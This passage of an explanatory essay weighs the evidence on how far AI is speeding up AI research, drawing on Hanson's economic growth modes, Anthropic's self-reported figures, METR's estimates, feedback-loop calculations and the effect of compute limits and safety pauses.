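Economic history is a rough precedent for repeated accelerations. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that three periods of exponential growth, which he calls modes, describe the record well. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives their doubling times.

| Mode | Doubling time of world output |
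|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

The world economy now grows more slowly than the last row suggests, because in Hanson's model it is still a mixture of farming and industry. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred, or roughly eight doublings, and grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If a fourth mode sped up growth by a similar factor, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson says only that the record "weakly suggests" such a mode might appear within a century.

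The transitions are changes of slope, because they raise the growth rate without making output jump. They can also differ in how abrupt they are. Hanson's fit suggests that the industrial revolution was smoother than the shift to farming because industry and farming needed each other, whereas farming could replace hunting. AI can likewise advance faster than human researchers if it can do without them, but their pace will limit it if it needs their help.

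Hanson's forecasts have varied widely. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) put the present doubling time at 15 years and the next at between one month and four years. Two years later he expected a doubling time of days, and in the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky he expected about a month. With only two transitions to extrapolate from, small changes in the method change the forecast a lot.

The data are also very poor, because nobody measured output for nearly all of the two million years. Open Philanthropy credits Hanson with being the first to study output, rather than population, over such a long period. But he relied mainly on a series by the economist Brad De Long, which drew on older population estimates, and he revised the prehistoric part.

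Cold Takes' *a note on historical economic growth* points out that the faster growth of the last 200 years could be a new mode or the latest part of one continuous acceleration. The economist Michael Kremer took the second view in 1993. He found that population had grown at a percentage rate roughly proportional to its size, which is the equation above with *r* equal to 2. So the same history fits either three exponentials with abrupt changes between them or a single hyperbola.

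### How much AI research does AI do?

Companies began publishing figures on this in 2026, but many of them describe a company's own work by its own methods.

| Measure at Anthropic | Figure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Self-reported by the company |
| Share in which AI at least collaborates | Over 90% in August | Self-reported by the company |
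| Staff productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times in October | Self-reported by staff |
| Speed of progress on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 to 3 | METR's estimate from internal data |
| Share of the speed-up that comes from using AI | About 80%, very uncertain | METR's estimate from internal data |

Anthropic based the first two figures on a scale from Epoch AI, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains. At the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At the next level, it would find a problem, solve it and put the solution to use without human involvement, and Anthropic says Claude does this in no area it measured. The company drew on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D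 work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges as weaknesses that companies have no standard way to measure AI's role in R&D and that AI systems help assess work done by AI. Leading 26% of the work also needn't mean producing 26% of the progress, since the tasks AI leads may be the easier ones.

The twelvefold figure, which comes from informal Slack polls, is even weaker. According to Infobae, METR treats it as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

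Anthropic's own estimates of its overall speed-up stayed below 2x until the autumn. They were at least 1.5x in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as thezvi reports, and 1.7x in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's later estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. The company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at that doubled rate and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock-market listing in early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, which implies that it had not yet found a sustained doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed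 the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the study and is giving her own view.

METR also thinks that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free use of their models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces in *Anthropic Is Rapidly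 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

The 80% figure is open to dispute too. METR is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up by increasing its training computation faster than before. But researchers also use computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in a forum post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, that a company with faster researchers has good reason to buy more computing power. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. After allowing for growth in computing power for research, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

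The same formula shows how a twelvefold gain for staff and a twofold gain for the company can both be roughly true. If computing power stayed the same, twelve times as much labour would make progress only 3.9 times as fast, and doubling the speed of progress would take 3.5 times as much labour. The poll figure still looks too high, but by less than a direct comparison suggests.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

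A lasting doubling of speed is a change of slope. An explosion would require the speed to keep rising, and Cunningham and colleagues worked out what that would take. They ask whether progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour, training computation or other outside inputs. Their calculation follows one gain around the loop:

1. An AI one point better on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research more productive by some percentage.
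2. Over time, that raises the efficiency of AI algorithms by about the same percentage, since research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.
3. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

For a one-point rise in the index to lead to another full point in this way, it has to make research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9%. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose 16 points, and the productivity gain that Anthropic's researchers got from AI went from roughly nothing to fourfold, which is about 9% a point if spread evenly. But the fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high.

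At 9%, each point eventually leads to about 0.56 of another, which leads to 0.56 of that, and so on, as in a chain reaction below its critical point. Each point from outside the loop therefore grows to about 2.3 points in total. So feedback too weak to sustain itself could still more than double the pace of progress, and METR's finding doesn't contradict this calculation.

The feedback is probably also getting stronger. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each point raised productivity by about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues, who published in September before METR's report, don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Cotra warns that if the present acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Ord's mathematics is a reason for caution about both conclusions, because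 a measurement over a short period can't show whether the feedback will stay strong as AI improves.

### Chips, experiments and pauses

Better algorithms may not help until more computing power is available. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others which found that much past progress in algorithms helped mainly at large scale. In an extreme version, capability equals training computation multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training computation. If both are 10, capability is 100. If AI researchers raised algorithm quality to 1,000 overnight, capability would stay at 100 until somebody built more data centres.

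Experiments need chips as well. One estimate puts only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other training. Researchers haven't settled how far clever AI could make up for a chip shortage by choosing better experiments. METR saw no sign that Anthropic would hit a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind several times during the study.

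Progress could also accelerate in some fields and not others. AI improves most easily at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and these skills also help it optimise algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to begin in these narrow abilities than in the broader ones that most of the economy depends on.

People can deliberately lengthen the rounds for safety. Ord mentions pauses at set levels of capability and limits on how much capability may rise in a month, and he suggests requiring companies to report their generation times. A fixed pause has more effect as rounds get shorter. A three-month safety review adds an eighth to a two-year round but makes a one-month round four times as long. In Solomonoff's model with a one-month minimum, computers would be 4 times as fast after four years with such a review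 after every round, compared with 64 times as fast without the reviews.

The effect depends on what stops during the pause. If a company only delays the public release and keeps using the new model for research, the generation time stays the same. If it stops training but its researchers keep collecting ideas, the next model may improve by more. Progress would then come in fewer but larger steps, each more likely to break the trend.
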